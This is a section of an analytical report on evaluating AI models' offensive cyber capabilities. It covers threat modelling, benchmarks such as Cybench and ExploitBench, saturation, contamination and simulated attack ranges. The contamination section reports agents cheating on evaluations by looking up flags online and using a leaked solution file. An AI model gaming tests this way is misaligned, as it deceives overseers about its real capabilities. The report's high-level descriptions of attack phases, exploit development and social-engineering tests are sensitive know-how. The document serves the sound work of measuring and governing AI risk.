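Choosing challenges by skill keeps the suite small, because one challenge can test a skill, such as reconnaissance, that is useful in several types of attack. But it also makes the suite less representative of the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues list 32 representative techniques that the challenges cover. Eight belong to exploitation, which accounts for about a tenth of attackers' costs, and four belong to weaponization, which accounts for more than a third. Phishing and denial of service are in the basket but not on the list. Since one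 technique may feature in many challenges, the real imbalance could be smaller. A likely cause of the mismatch is the use of an existing library, which limits designers to tests that someone has already written.

The team's best-known recommendation, that testers should pay more attention to avoiding detection and keeping access, also fits poorly with the cost figures. Rodriguez and colleagues connect these skills mainly with installation and with command and control, the two phases with the smallest average shares of cost in the expert study. They make the recommendation partly because the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did comparatively well at such tasks. The recommendation may still be right, because making malicious software hard to detect could fall under weaponization, and an attacker who gets caught can lose the whole operation, a loss that costs measured in working days don't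 include.

### The cost differential score

In the fourth stage, evaluators would turn test results into a cost differential score, an estimate of how much less an attack would cost with the model than without it. This requires knowing what each phase costs with the model and without AI. The expert study provides the cost without AI for 13 famous attacks, but the paper doesn't measure the cost with the model. It reports the percentage of attempts that succeeded, by skill and by difficulty, and includes a heatmap of "potential cost reduction". The heatmap has a column for each phase and a row for six of the seven attack types (cross-site scripting is missing again), but no numbers.

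An agent's success rate does not measure how much it would reduce the cost of an attack. If an agent solves half the challenges in an area, the saving could be far below 50%, because the other half may contain nearly all the expensive work and someone still has to check the agent's output. An agent that never finishes a challenge, however, might save a human expert several days by doing the first part of each one. To convert success rates into costs, evaluators would need to know how long people take on the same challenges and how much of a real attack phase each challenge represents. Without that information, the heatmap is best read as informed judgement and the score as a proposal.

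Google DeepMind built on this idea for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), studying more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each phase, and the company estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates give a version of the missing number, though from a forecast rather than a test.

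The tests then help the company judge how much cheaper the model would make a high-impact attack on average. Yet the headline results are still counts of solved challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's "key skills" benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The company gave no cost figure with these headline results. It concluded that the model had reached the threshold for an early warning but not the level at which the company expects severe additional harm.

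### Starting from disasters or from single incidents

The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser procedure, threat modelling, in which a company works out who might misuse its model, how, and with what result. Companies typically start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, whereas DeepMind also considers how common an attack is when choosing its basket. They can find these outcomes in historical disasters, such as NotPetya or the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, or by consulting experts and holding workshops. They then write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the phases of the attack and the likely damage, and state their assumptions, including the attacker's skills and resources.

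From there, the forum's procedure comes close to DeepMind's. Companies look for the phases in which an attacker would need AI or gain a large advantage from it. They can follow up with "bottleneck assessments", tests for capabilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. The forum lists five:

- helping to plan an attack
- discovering new exploitable flaws
- developing complex malware
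- gaining higher privileges within a system
- attacking a well-defended target autonomously

In each case, the evaluator asks whether the model does the task significantly better than other resources available to the attacker. A success rate alone omits this comparison, so a model could score highly on work that a free scanning tool does just as well.

Participants in workshops and tabletop exercises can imagine attacks that have no precedent, which methods that rely on records alone cannot provide. But nobody has frequency data for an imagined attack, so participants may settle on the most vivid one. The connection from scenario to test is also weak, because the forum only advises companies to "consider" mapping their threat models to evaluations, and its example benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary software engineering. A company could follow this advice and still not test the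 phase it had identified as the bottleneck in its own scenario.

Irregular uses incidents in finer detail to build the multi-step tests in its *CyScenarioBench*. Designers analyse a real incident and extract the attacker's decisions, the constraints on them and the conditions in the target's systems. They turn these into an attack tree, a branching diagram of the possible routes to a goal, and note which capabilities and environmental conditions each step requires. Finally, they build a simulated network that resembles a real organisation's systems but that no model has seen.

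That last step addresses a problem with any test based on past attacks. The most famous attacks are also the most written about, so a model may have read how the original unfolded. Irregular therefore builds each environment from scratch and keeps the scenarios private. The tree also shows how an early choice can open or close later routes, which phase-by-phase costing misses. But outsiders cannot judge whether the source incidents are typical, because Irregular does not name any of them in its description. The company also accepts that a simulation cannot fully reproduce the complexity and human behaviour of a real organisation.

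Designers can use this kind of incident analysis to make a test realistic once they have chosen its subject, but not to decide how many tests each area deserves. DeepMind's cost estimates address that question.

### How far past attacks are a guide

Incident records come mostly from a period when attackers had to pay for human labour at every step. They leave out attacks that were too expensive to carry out, which could become possible if costs fall. The bottleneck will also move if models make weaponization cheap. Another phase will then account for the largest share of the cost, and a test suite based on the old shares will focus on the wrong work.

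*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) acknowledges that established frameworks such as ATT&CK were not designed with AI-assisted attackers in mind. It proposes looking for places where AI could make an attack faster, cheaper or easier. This is sensible, but it is limited by how well evaluators can foresee what AI will do.

Attackers' use of AI has changed quickly since the team assembled its basket. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had moved within the past year from using AI for productivity to deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reported that by November 2026 Google had found a system that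 studied software updates and built attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. The system could attempt these attacks without a person directing each step.

Yet attackers' targets had changed much less than their tools. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Matthews that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a much larger scale. If he is right, the types of attack in the basket remain a reasonable guide, but cost estimates based on a human expert's working days are badly out of date.

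Those estimates were uncertain from the start. Rodriguez and colleagues used ranges, confidence ratings and peer review, and they acknowledge that judging an attack's impact is considerably subjective. But all ten experts worked for the same company, no attack had more than two initial estimates, and the published averages have no ranges. The finding that weaponization is often a bottleneck is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts, because it held in 9 of the 13 attacks and does not depend on one extreme case.

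The misuse records have a different weakness in that they contain only what Google noticed. Rodriguez and colleagues cite Google's published analysis of such misuse. According to TechTarget, that analysis draws on research from 2024 and focuses largely on government-backed groups, many of which used Google's own Gemini chatbot. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware would leave nothing in Gemini's logs. Mandiant's records fill part of this gap because they come from victims' networks, but they include only breaches that somebody discovered.

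Discovery can also depend on luck. Google found the update-studying system on a server that its operator had left exposed. The company also told Matthews that autonomous tools often leave recognisable traces, and that it expects attacks to become harder to detect. The records therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and they may become less complete as the tools improve. They are also biased towards what current models do well, since attackers have little reason to keep using AI for tasks it fails at. Even 12,000 attempts provide little evidence about a phase in which only a much better model would help.

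Rodriguez and colleagues respond that they will keep updating the attack chains, the bottleneck analysis and the tests as models develop and new misuse comes to light. The Frontier Model Forum likewise wants companies to revise their threat models, including the underlying assumptions, in response to incident reports and test results. Regular updates would add new types of attack and correct outdated cost estimates, but only after someone notices the change, and attacks that nobody detects would still be missing.

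Updates also make scores harder to compare over time, since a newer model may score lower than an older one only because its tests are harder. Google DeepMind avoided this problem by reporting Gemini 3 Pro's results on both versions of its benchmark. This works until models solve every challenge in the older version, and Gemini 3 Pro had only one hard challenge left to solve.

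## Tests of single skills

After deciding which skills matter, evaluators usually begin with narrow tasks that each test one skill. Designers isolate that skill by giving the agent anything it would need other skills to get. For example, a test of exploit development can supply a known flaw so that the agent does not have to find one, and a test of reverse engineering can supply the finished program so that the agent does not have to break into a network to steal it. A failure then points to a weakness in the skill being tested. However, many cyber skills are difficult to isolate because they are hard to use on their own.

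### The British suite of 2024

UK AISI's tests of o1 were an early attempt to measure single skills across several areas. Newer models have long overtaken o1, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about the method.

Experts inside and outside the institute wrote 32 of the 47 tasks, and the institute adapted the other 15 from a public competition. For each task, reviewers considered all nine of the institute's areas and rated how much skill an attacker would need in each:

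| Level | Skill needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security |
| 2 | Apprentice, with 1 to 3 years of professional experience |
| 3 | Practitioner, with 3 to 10 years |
| 4 | Expert, with deep knowledge of several areas |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state |

Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed its ratings, and an in-house researcher then adjusted them for consistency. For the competition tasks, reviewers could also see how human competitors had done. Those results were an imperfect guide, because the institute cut the instructions down to its own minimal format and some competitors may have had more information.

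In one task, the agent has to use a poorly secured terminal to obtain login details and then get into another machine. Reviewers rated the task apprentice level for finding flaws but non-expert level for operating systems, planning and execution, so it counts towards the apprentice score in the first area and the non-expert score in the other three.

US AISI and UK AISI reported these pass@10 results for o1:

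| Area | Non-expert tasks | Apprentice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 79% | 36% |
| Exploiting flaws | 71% | 38% |
| Network operations | 60% | Too few tasks to judge |
| Operating systems | 60% | 60%, on three tasks |
| Planning and execution | "Competent", with no figure | None solved |

Scores fell sharply with difficulty in the first two areas, which had the most usable data. The operating-systems row covers only three tasks, so it reveals little. An older Claude model also had a pass@10 of 60% on these tasks, but succeeded on only 13% of single attempts, compared with 60% for o1. Success did not strictly follow the difficulty levels. o1 failed one non-expert task in all ten attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a practitioner-level task that o1 could not.

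o1's overall score at apprentice level is uncertain, because the institutes give 46% in their summary and 36% in their results section. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46%, so o1 either tied with it or trailed by 10 points. There were 13 apprentice tasks. Solving six of them would give 46%, but no whole number of tasks gives 36%. That figure is also o1's apprentice score for finding flaws, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The arithmetic is not conclusive, though, since no whole number out of three gives the 60% for operating systems.

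### Where isolation fails

Of the 47 British tasks, 29 involved operating systems, and 13 of those also involved network operations. (The institutes counted only 12 network tasks in total, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) The institutes acknowledged that this overlap biases the scores, because a model may fail a task in one area for lack of skill in another.

The bias can be large. Suppose an agent can do the operating-system part of a task 90% of the time and the network part 50% of the time. If the two are independent, it completes the task 45% of the time, and that 45% counts towards its score in both areas. Its operating-system score is then half what it should be. An agent with the opposite strengths would get the same two scores.

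US AISI and UK AISI list four things that reduce the bias:

- the scoring mechanism
- some tasks that involve only one area
- a wide range of tasks that need different skills
- the tendency of a model's skills to correlate across tasks

Tasks that test a single area are the most direct remedy, but every model solved the only such task for operating systems. A wide range of tasks also helps if the combinations of areas vary enough. For example, an agent that solves operating-system tasks except when they involve networks probably lacks network skills. The scoring mechanism is hard to assess because the section the institutes cite for it describes experts reading transcripts but gives no scoring rule. Reading transcripts would certainly help, since an expert can see where the agent got stuck. Correlation between skills makes a mistaken diagnosis less likely, but if a model's skills always rose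 and fell together, there would be little reason to score them separately.

A test can also fail to isolate a skill when an agent succeeds without using it. ExploitGym, a benchmark released in 2026, asks agents to turn known flaws into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within a two-hour limit per task, but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The other 69 would be real successes for an attacker, but they are little evidence of whether the model could exploit the flaw it was given. ExploitGym therefore uses a second model to judge which flaw the agent exploited, and counts only successes that used the intended one.

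### Cybench's competition puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes its 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Fifteen are in cryptography, 8 in web security, 6 in reverse engineering, 4 in forensics and 2 in binary exploitation, and the other 5 are miscellaneous. A model can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on the two binary exploitation puzzles, so Cybench provides almost no information about that skill separately.

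The categories also differ less than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe all of these puzzles as finding and exploiting one or more flaws. The categories mostly differ in the kind of system that contains the flaw, such as a website, a cipher or a compiled program. This explains why the American and British testers classed the puzzles mainly under finding and exploiting flaws.

Cybench measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took during the competition. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, no model working without help solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. In the American tests of December 2024, o1 solved one that had taken 75 minutes. First solve time is more objective than a reviewer's rating but still noisy, because team sizes varied and one competition's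 times came only from its top eight teams.

Zhang and colleagues also divided each puzzle into subtasks, which are questions about intermediate steps, such as which file contains the flaw. An agent that answers four of five questions correctly scores four-fifths instead of zero, and evaluators can see which step it failed. But the questions are also hints, since an agent asked to name the flawed file knows that there is one. The team therefore reported scores with the questions (guided) and without them (unguided) separately.

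### Graded outcomes in ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit without asking leading questions. The benchmark, published in May 2026, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome and related browsers. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the official fix, but no example of an attack. Since the agent doesn't have to find the flaw, the benchmark tests only exploit development.

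Software then checks for 16 outcomes, grouped into five stages. The agent must reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside the engine, extend that control past the engine's protective barrier and finally take over the program. The last of the 16 outcomes is running the attacker's own code. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws four of the nine models made each kind of progress, in the best of three attempts:

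| Progress | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Gained limited control in the engine | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Got past the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graded outcomes show differences between models that a single threshold for success would understate or hide. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, and by that measure the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have looked moderate, at 37 to 27. If only complete success had counted, all eight publicly available models would have scored zero, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5.

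They also show where each model stalled, though not always why. Models often stopped progressing well before using all 300 turns, so Lee and Brumley concluded that they were limited by their reasoning rather than the number of turns. In separate runs, Lee and Brumley reminded agents to keep working or to submit what they had. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which also uses ExploitBench, warns that evaluations may miss capability if they end when the agent stops on its own.

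Lee and Brumley deliberately kept the benchmark narrow. They did not test whether an attack would work reliably on other versions of the software, or whether an agent could turn it into something an attacker could deploy.

Scores have since risen to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 100% for Astra, 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each score is the average share of outcomes the model reached per flaw, with full credit for any flaw on which it ran its own code. Because partial successes count, Sol's 78.5% is not the share of flaws it fully exploited. Astra's 100% means that it succeeded completely on all 41 flaws, up from 18 for the best model four months earlier.

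### What specialised benchmarks add

General suites often have only a handful of tasks in each area, while specialised benchmarks can test one area in depth. Cybench, for example, has six reverse-engineering puzzles. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 432 challenges in just one branch of reverse engineering, the analysis of programs that encrypt data. The challenges cover every combination of 48 encryption algorithms, three insecure ways of handling keys and three levels of program complexity, so evaluators can change one factor at a time and measure its effect.

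Each challenge has four parts worth 25 points: identifying the algorithm, recovering the key, reproducing the program's behaviour and finding the flag. Weaker models earned points on the first two but fell far behind on the others. GPT-5.4 did best among the models, with 64 points out of 100, while a team of three human experts scored 92. This comparison probably understates the humans' lead, because they had one attempt and worked only on the most complex versions, whereas the model's score is its best of three attempts, averaged over all versions. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, so its score is weak evidence of what today's leading models can do.

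CREBench tests whether a model can understand a program that uses encryption. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can break the encryption itself, one of the rare abilities that Irregular calls cyber-strengths. Its 191 schemes come mostly from public competitions to choose encryption standards. Their weaknesses were not planted for solvers to find, unlike those in Cybench's cryptography puzzles.

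Experts had already found practical attacks on 49 of these schemes, and the five models tested broke between 32 and 42 of them. The other 142 had no known practical attack, and the models broke between 6 and 12 of those at full strength. Two models independently found a previously unreported attack on an encryption scheme called SpoC. A puzzle with a planted weakness cannot show that a model can find a new attack, because the puzzle's designer already knows the answer.

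SCONE-bench, which Cheng and colleagues describe, tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. It scores a model by how much money the model could steal in a simulation. On 12 recent cases, Mythos Preview took about $35 million. This score is closer to a measure of harm than a success rate is, but a single contract that holds a lot of money can dominate the total.

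An evaluator could run all of these benchmarks, testing some skills in depth, and still have no results for reconnaissance or social engineering.

### Saturation at the hard end

A saturated test no longer covers the hardest work in its area. A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest tasks in the test, but not how much more it could do, so the test can't distinguish between models with perfect scores even if they differ greatly in ability. Cybench has probably reached this point. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that testers gave it, in all ten trials.

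The obvious fix is to add harder tasks, but these are more difficult to prepare at the higher skill levels, which matter most for testing the strongest models. The British suite stopped at expert level. US AISI and UK AISI described automated tests at the nation-state levels as inherently difficult to prepare, because real nation-state attackers use so much skill and so many resources.

Areas do not saturate together. Irregular has a suite of 22 narrow tasks called Atomic Challenges, which covers three areas:

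| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The tasks in the first two areas are now too easy to measure any improvement over Astra, so evaluators would need harder ones there. The evasion tasks can still measure improvement and are worth keeping.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and the CVE-Bench benchmark as saturated. It replaced them with ExploitBench, ExploitGym, two other public benchmarks and two internal ones. All six test finding flaws, exploiting them or reverse engineering, so the change added harder tests in areas that were already well covered. Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym's tasks, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But SRE-Bench, another of the new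 benchmarks, was close to saturation the first time OpenAI reported a score on it, with Astra solving 99.2% of its challenges within four attempts.

CryptanalysisBench has a better way to stay difficult. For schemes with no practical attack, Fluri and colleagues made weakened versions, for instance by shortening the key. The researchers can replace these with stronger versions as models improve, up to the original scheme. The five models broke between 24 and 61 of the weakened versions. However, weakening a scheme sometimes introduced an accidental flaw, which models then exploited.

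### Contamination from published solutions

A high score can also come from contamination, when a model has had access to the answers, for example because its training text included published solutions. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing recent puzzles, nearly half of which were released after the training cutoff of most models they tested. This precaution stops working once developers train models on newer text.

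An agent can also find the answer during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, describes agents in CAISI's own evaluations searching the internet for Cybench flags and walkthroughs. Some also found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. This can inflate scores even on tasks published after a model's training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports similar behaviour in the British institute's cyber evaluations, with cheating rates of 7.8% for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

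Test designers can deny credit for copied answers. ExploitBench's grading software changes details of the environment between rounds and gives credit only if an attack works in every round. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, and none earned credit. This stops a model from copying an old attack exactly, but the model may still remember the method. Fluri and colleagues checked for this by reading the records of successful attacks on schemes that experts had already broken. In many cases, the model had found a different attack or a variation on the published one, which suggests that it did more than recall the published attack.

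OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser time limits.

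Contamination is not the only possible cause of the fall from 100% to 39%. The newer test also includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. Still, the newer test is better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar flaws, and two models score far apart on it even though their scores on the original were much closer.

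A model that remembers a published method could still use it against a computer whose owner never installed the fix, and most attackers target known flaws. But remembering that method is much weaker evidence that the model could exploit a flaw nobody has written about, so a contaminated score is most misleading when evaluators use it to predict attacks on such flaws.

SRE-Bench avoids published answers by using 19 privately written programs, but it did not stay difficult. Other teams use live tests, whose answers do not exist when the test begins. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) enters agents in capture-the-flag competitions as they happen. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest live events, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. *X.js* (2026) turns newly published security advisories for one family of web software into test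 cases, and has 1,159 so far.

Using fresh tasks makes scores from different years hard to compare. The typical flawed package in X.js had roughly 250 lines of code in cases from 2021 or 2022, compared with 6,100 in cases from 2026. A model that scores the same on old and new cases may therefore be doing much harder work on the new ones.

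## Tests of whole attacks in simulated networks and real systems

An agent that does well on single tasks may still be unable to complete a whole attack, which requires it to choose what to do first, use what it learned many steps earlier, and notice when its own actions have gone wrong. According to Irregular, models commonly succeed at individual tasks such as network analysis but fail when they have to order those tasks or fix their own errors.

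Short tasks hide these weaknesses because mistakes have little time to build up. Suppose a scenario has 32 dependent steps, the agent completes each with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is p^32, which is 19% if p is 95% and 72% if p is 99%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two agents. If the weaker agent could recover by noticing every failure and making one more independent try at that step, its chance of finishing would rise from 19% to 92%.

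OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had near-perfect scores on long single tasks but could not reliably complete a whole simulated attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six single tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a tight token limit, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit. But it finished AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the range is longer than the single tasks and needs a wider set of skills.

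Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk" because they conceal such failures. That seems backwards, since concealing a model's failures makes it look more dangerous than it is. Such tests could still underestimate risk once they are saturated, because scores would no longer rise as models got better at combining skills.

### The three levels of CyScenarioBench

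Irregular's CyScenarioBench draws its scenarios from real incidents and tests models at three levels: tasks, paths that contain tasks, and campaigns that contain paths.

| Level | What the agent attempts | What the test measures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One self-contained action | A basic skill | No ordering or adaptation |
| Path | Several steps along one branch of the attack tree | Planning, decisions and use of earlier information | Only part of an operation |
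| Campaign | A full simulated attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty | Ability to complete an operation, adapt and recover | Complex to design, with a risk of contamination |

An evaluator can use the nesting to investigate a failure. If an agent fails a campaign but completes each of its paths separately, it probably has trouble choosing between routes or keeping track of a long operation. If it also fails a path, the evaluator can test the tasks within that path.

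The benchmark also records how agents fail, such as by losing track of earlier information, taking the wrong branch, following a plan to a dead end or troubleshooting badly. It also counts how often an agent assumes an impossible change to the network, for example by acting as though it controls a machine it never reached. These are mostly failures of coordination rather than technical knowledge, and a single task would rarely reveal them. Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors accumulate over a long run are still coarse and may miss a gradual decline.

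Some scenarios test skills that most simulated networks leave out, including social engineering. The agent tries to deceive simulated employees, whose caution varies with their role. It has to keep its story consistent over several exchanges and adjust when an employee becomes suspicious. The value of this test depends on how closely the simulated employees resemble real ones. Irregular bases the simulated employees' decisions on behaviour observed in security research.

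Lateral movement is also prominent, although SOLVE+ does not score it as a capability. In a CyScenarioBench scenario, the agent must keep track of what access it has, decide whether to move to another system or keep exploring the current one, and avoid alerting monitoring tools.

The benchmark does not yet fully cover operations by several agents working together. This gap is becoming more important, since a swarm of autonomous agents recently sustained an intrusion for several days, according to Irregular.

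### Real systems with an open route

Designers of a simulated network build or choose everything in it, so they can easily make it simpler than the systems people use. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, routers, databases and online services instead. Irregular hosts its own copies of these for testing and keeps their usual defences in place wherever the test setup allows.

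Irregular could have let models search for flaws in systems on the open internet. Such searches produce real discoveries, but the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck, so they are hard to repeat or compare between models. A discovered flaw also may not be usable in an attack, because the flawed code may never run in the system as its owner has set it up.

FrontierCyber makes runs comparable by fixing three things:

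- **Environment:** the system under attack. Small changes matter, because installing one default application can open or close a route.
- **Objective:** the outcome the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after a restart. It is the same for every model.
- **Configuration:** the agent's starting position, tools, information, login details, and time or token budget.

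Irregular doesn't tell the agent which flaw to look for or which method to use. Scoring is still objective, because each system contains a hidden value that an agent can obtain only by achieving the goal.

A challenge's configuration has a large effect on which parts of an attack it tests. Even with the same phone and objective, one challenge may start outside the device, so the agent has to get in, while another may start inside an ordinary application, so the agent only has to extend the access it already has.

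To give every run the same starting point, evaluators must also reset the target system thoroughly after each one. In their own tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left in the target system. An evaluator who missed this would credit the later model with skills it had not used.

Results on real products are harder to compare over time than results in a private simulation, because the products receive updates and their flaws become public. Irregular records each version of the benchmark as a dated snapshot, but warns that this is not enough to make a June run of one model comparable with a September run of another. Even if the systems are identical, a flaw that was unknown in June may have a published explanation by September. To compare an old model with a new one, testers have to run both at the same time.

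Letting models choose their own route to an objective also makes coverage hard to plan, because the designer cannot know beforehand which skills a challenge will test. One model might analyse a program in depth, while another might reach the same objective by noticing an insecure setting. The designer could not tell which skills were used from a record of successes alone. Because the route is open, the designer can also only estimate a challenge's difficulty in advance, so Irregular judges a model on its results across the whole suite rather than on any single challenge.

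### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

By contrast, AISI describes its first two ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arranged into sequential attack chains. Because the designers chose the steps, they knew roughly what each one would test.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve The Last Ones in full, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over half of the total.

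AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. The new checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, but with so few attempts, chance could easily explain the rise. The result was clearer on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed it before, and the new checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

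The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure did not show whether it lacked the skills for the industrial part. The newer checkpoint's success showed that it could handle both parts, at least in this range.

Both ranges are small, undefended networks, and the agent starts with access to them. A full solve is therefore little evidence of whether an agent can break into a network or attack a well-protected organisation. AISI built harder ranges to test attacks on better-protected networks.

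### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether models could find and use a way through a network that had no intentionally planted route and whose design had passed a security review. AISI built the range over five months with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

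As Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on its machines. AISI told the agents only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives results for three OpenAI models:

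| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises coverage that contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test, because this compares building a test with passing it. The test had no baseline from human attackers.

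GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which by the usual 95% standard is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs, the figure is 76%. The range therefore provides no evidence that either model succeeds more often than the other, although GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper. The two models saturated the range, at least by success rate, the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

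The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of work in its earlier ranges. An agent has less need for such research in a range like The Last Ones, where the designers have made sure that a workable route exists. Leaving the route open increased coverage in this respect, because it gave the models a reason to use a skill that the older ranges had not brought out.

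AISI's results are limited to attacks by models whose cyber safeguards it had switched off, with no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. They therefore provide no evidence that the models could evade active defenders or keep their access once someone tried to remove them.

One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the network easier to attack than a fully updated one with every protection on. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old, half-forgotten systems. The effect of this is less clear, because there were fewer possible ways in but also less to search through. The agents had no internet access, which a human attacker would normally have.

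These conditions may partly explain why AISI's findings differ from Irregular's. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model solved AISI's hardened range in every completed run. The two testers used different targets, and targets can be hardened to different degrees. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but a network can be made harder to attack than it was.

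GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the successes. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Better agent software or a human guiding the agent could also improve results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It said the successes support OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models.

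### What the setup error left untested

The agents were supposed to break in from outside the company's protected systems, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach internal systems without first compromising the machines on its outer edge. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers this equivalent to "assumed compromise", a test in which the attacker already has a foothold.

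The solves are still good evidence about the rest of the attack, since the models had to find their own way from that foothold to control of the research section. Perhaps these models could also have broken in from outside, but the runs did not test that. The error also does not obviously explain the difference between the models. It was a fault in the range, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opportunity and still failed.

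The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also begin after the attacker has gained access, so none of the three ranges has tested the first stage of an attack on a company network. FrontierCyber provides some evidence about gaining access because some of its challenges begin outside the target, but getting into a phone or a single online service is different from getting into a company's network. Even without the error, Zero Energy would have tested only technical ways of getting in, because it has no employees for an agent to deceive.

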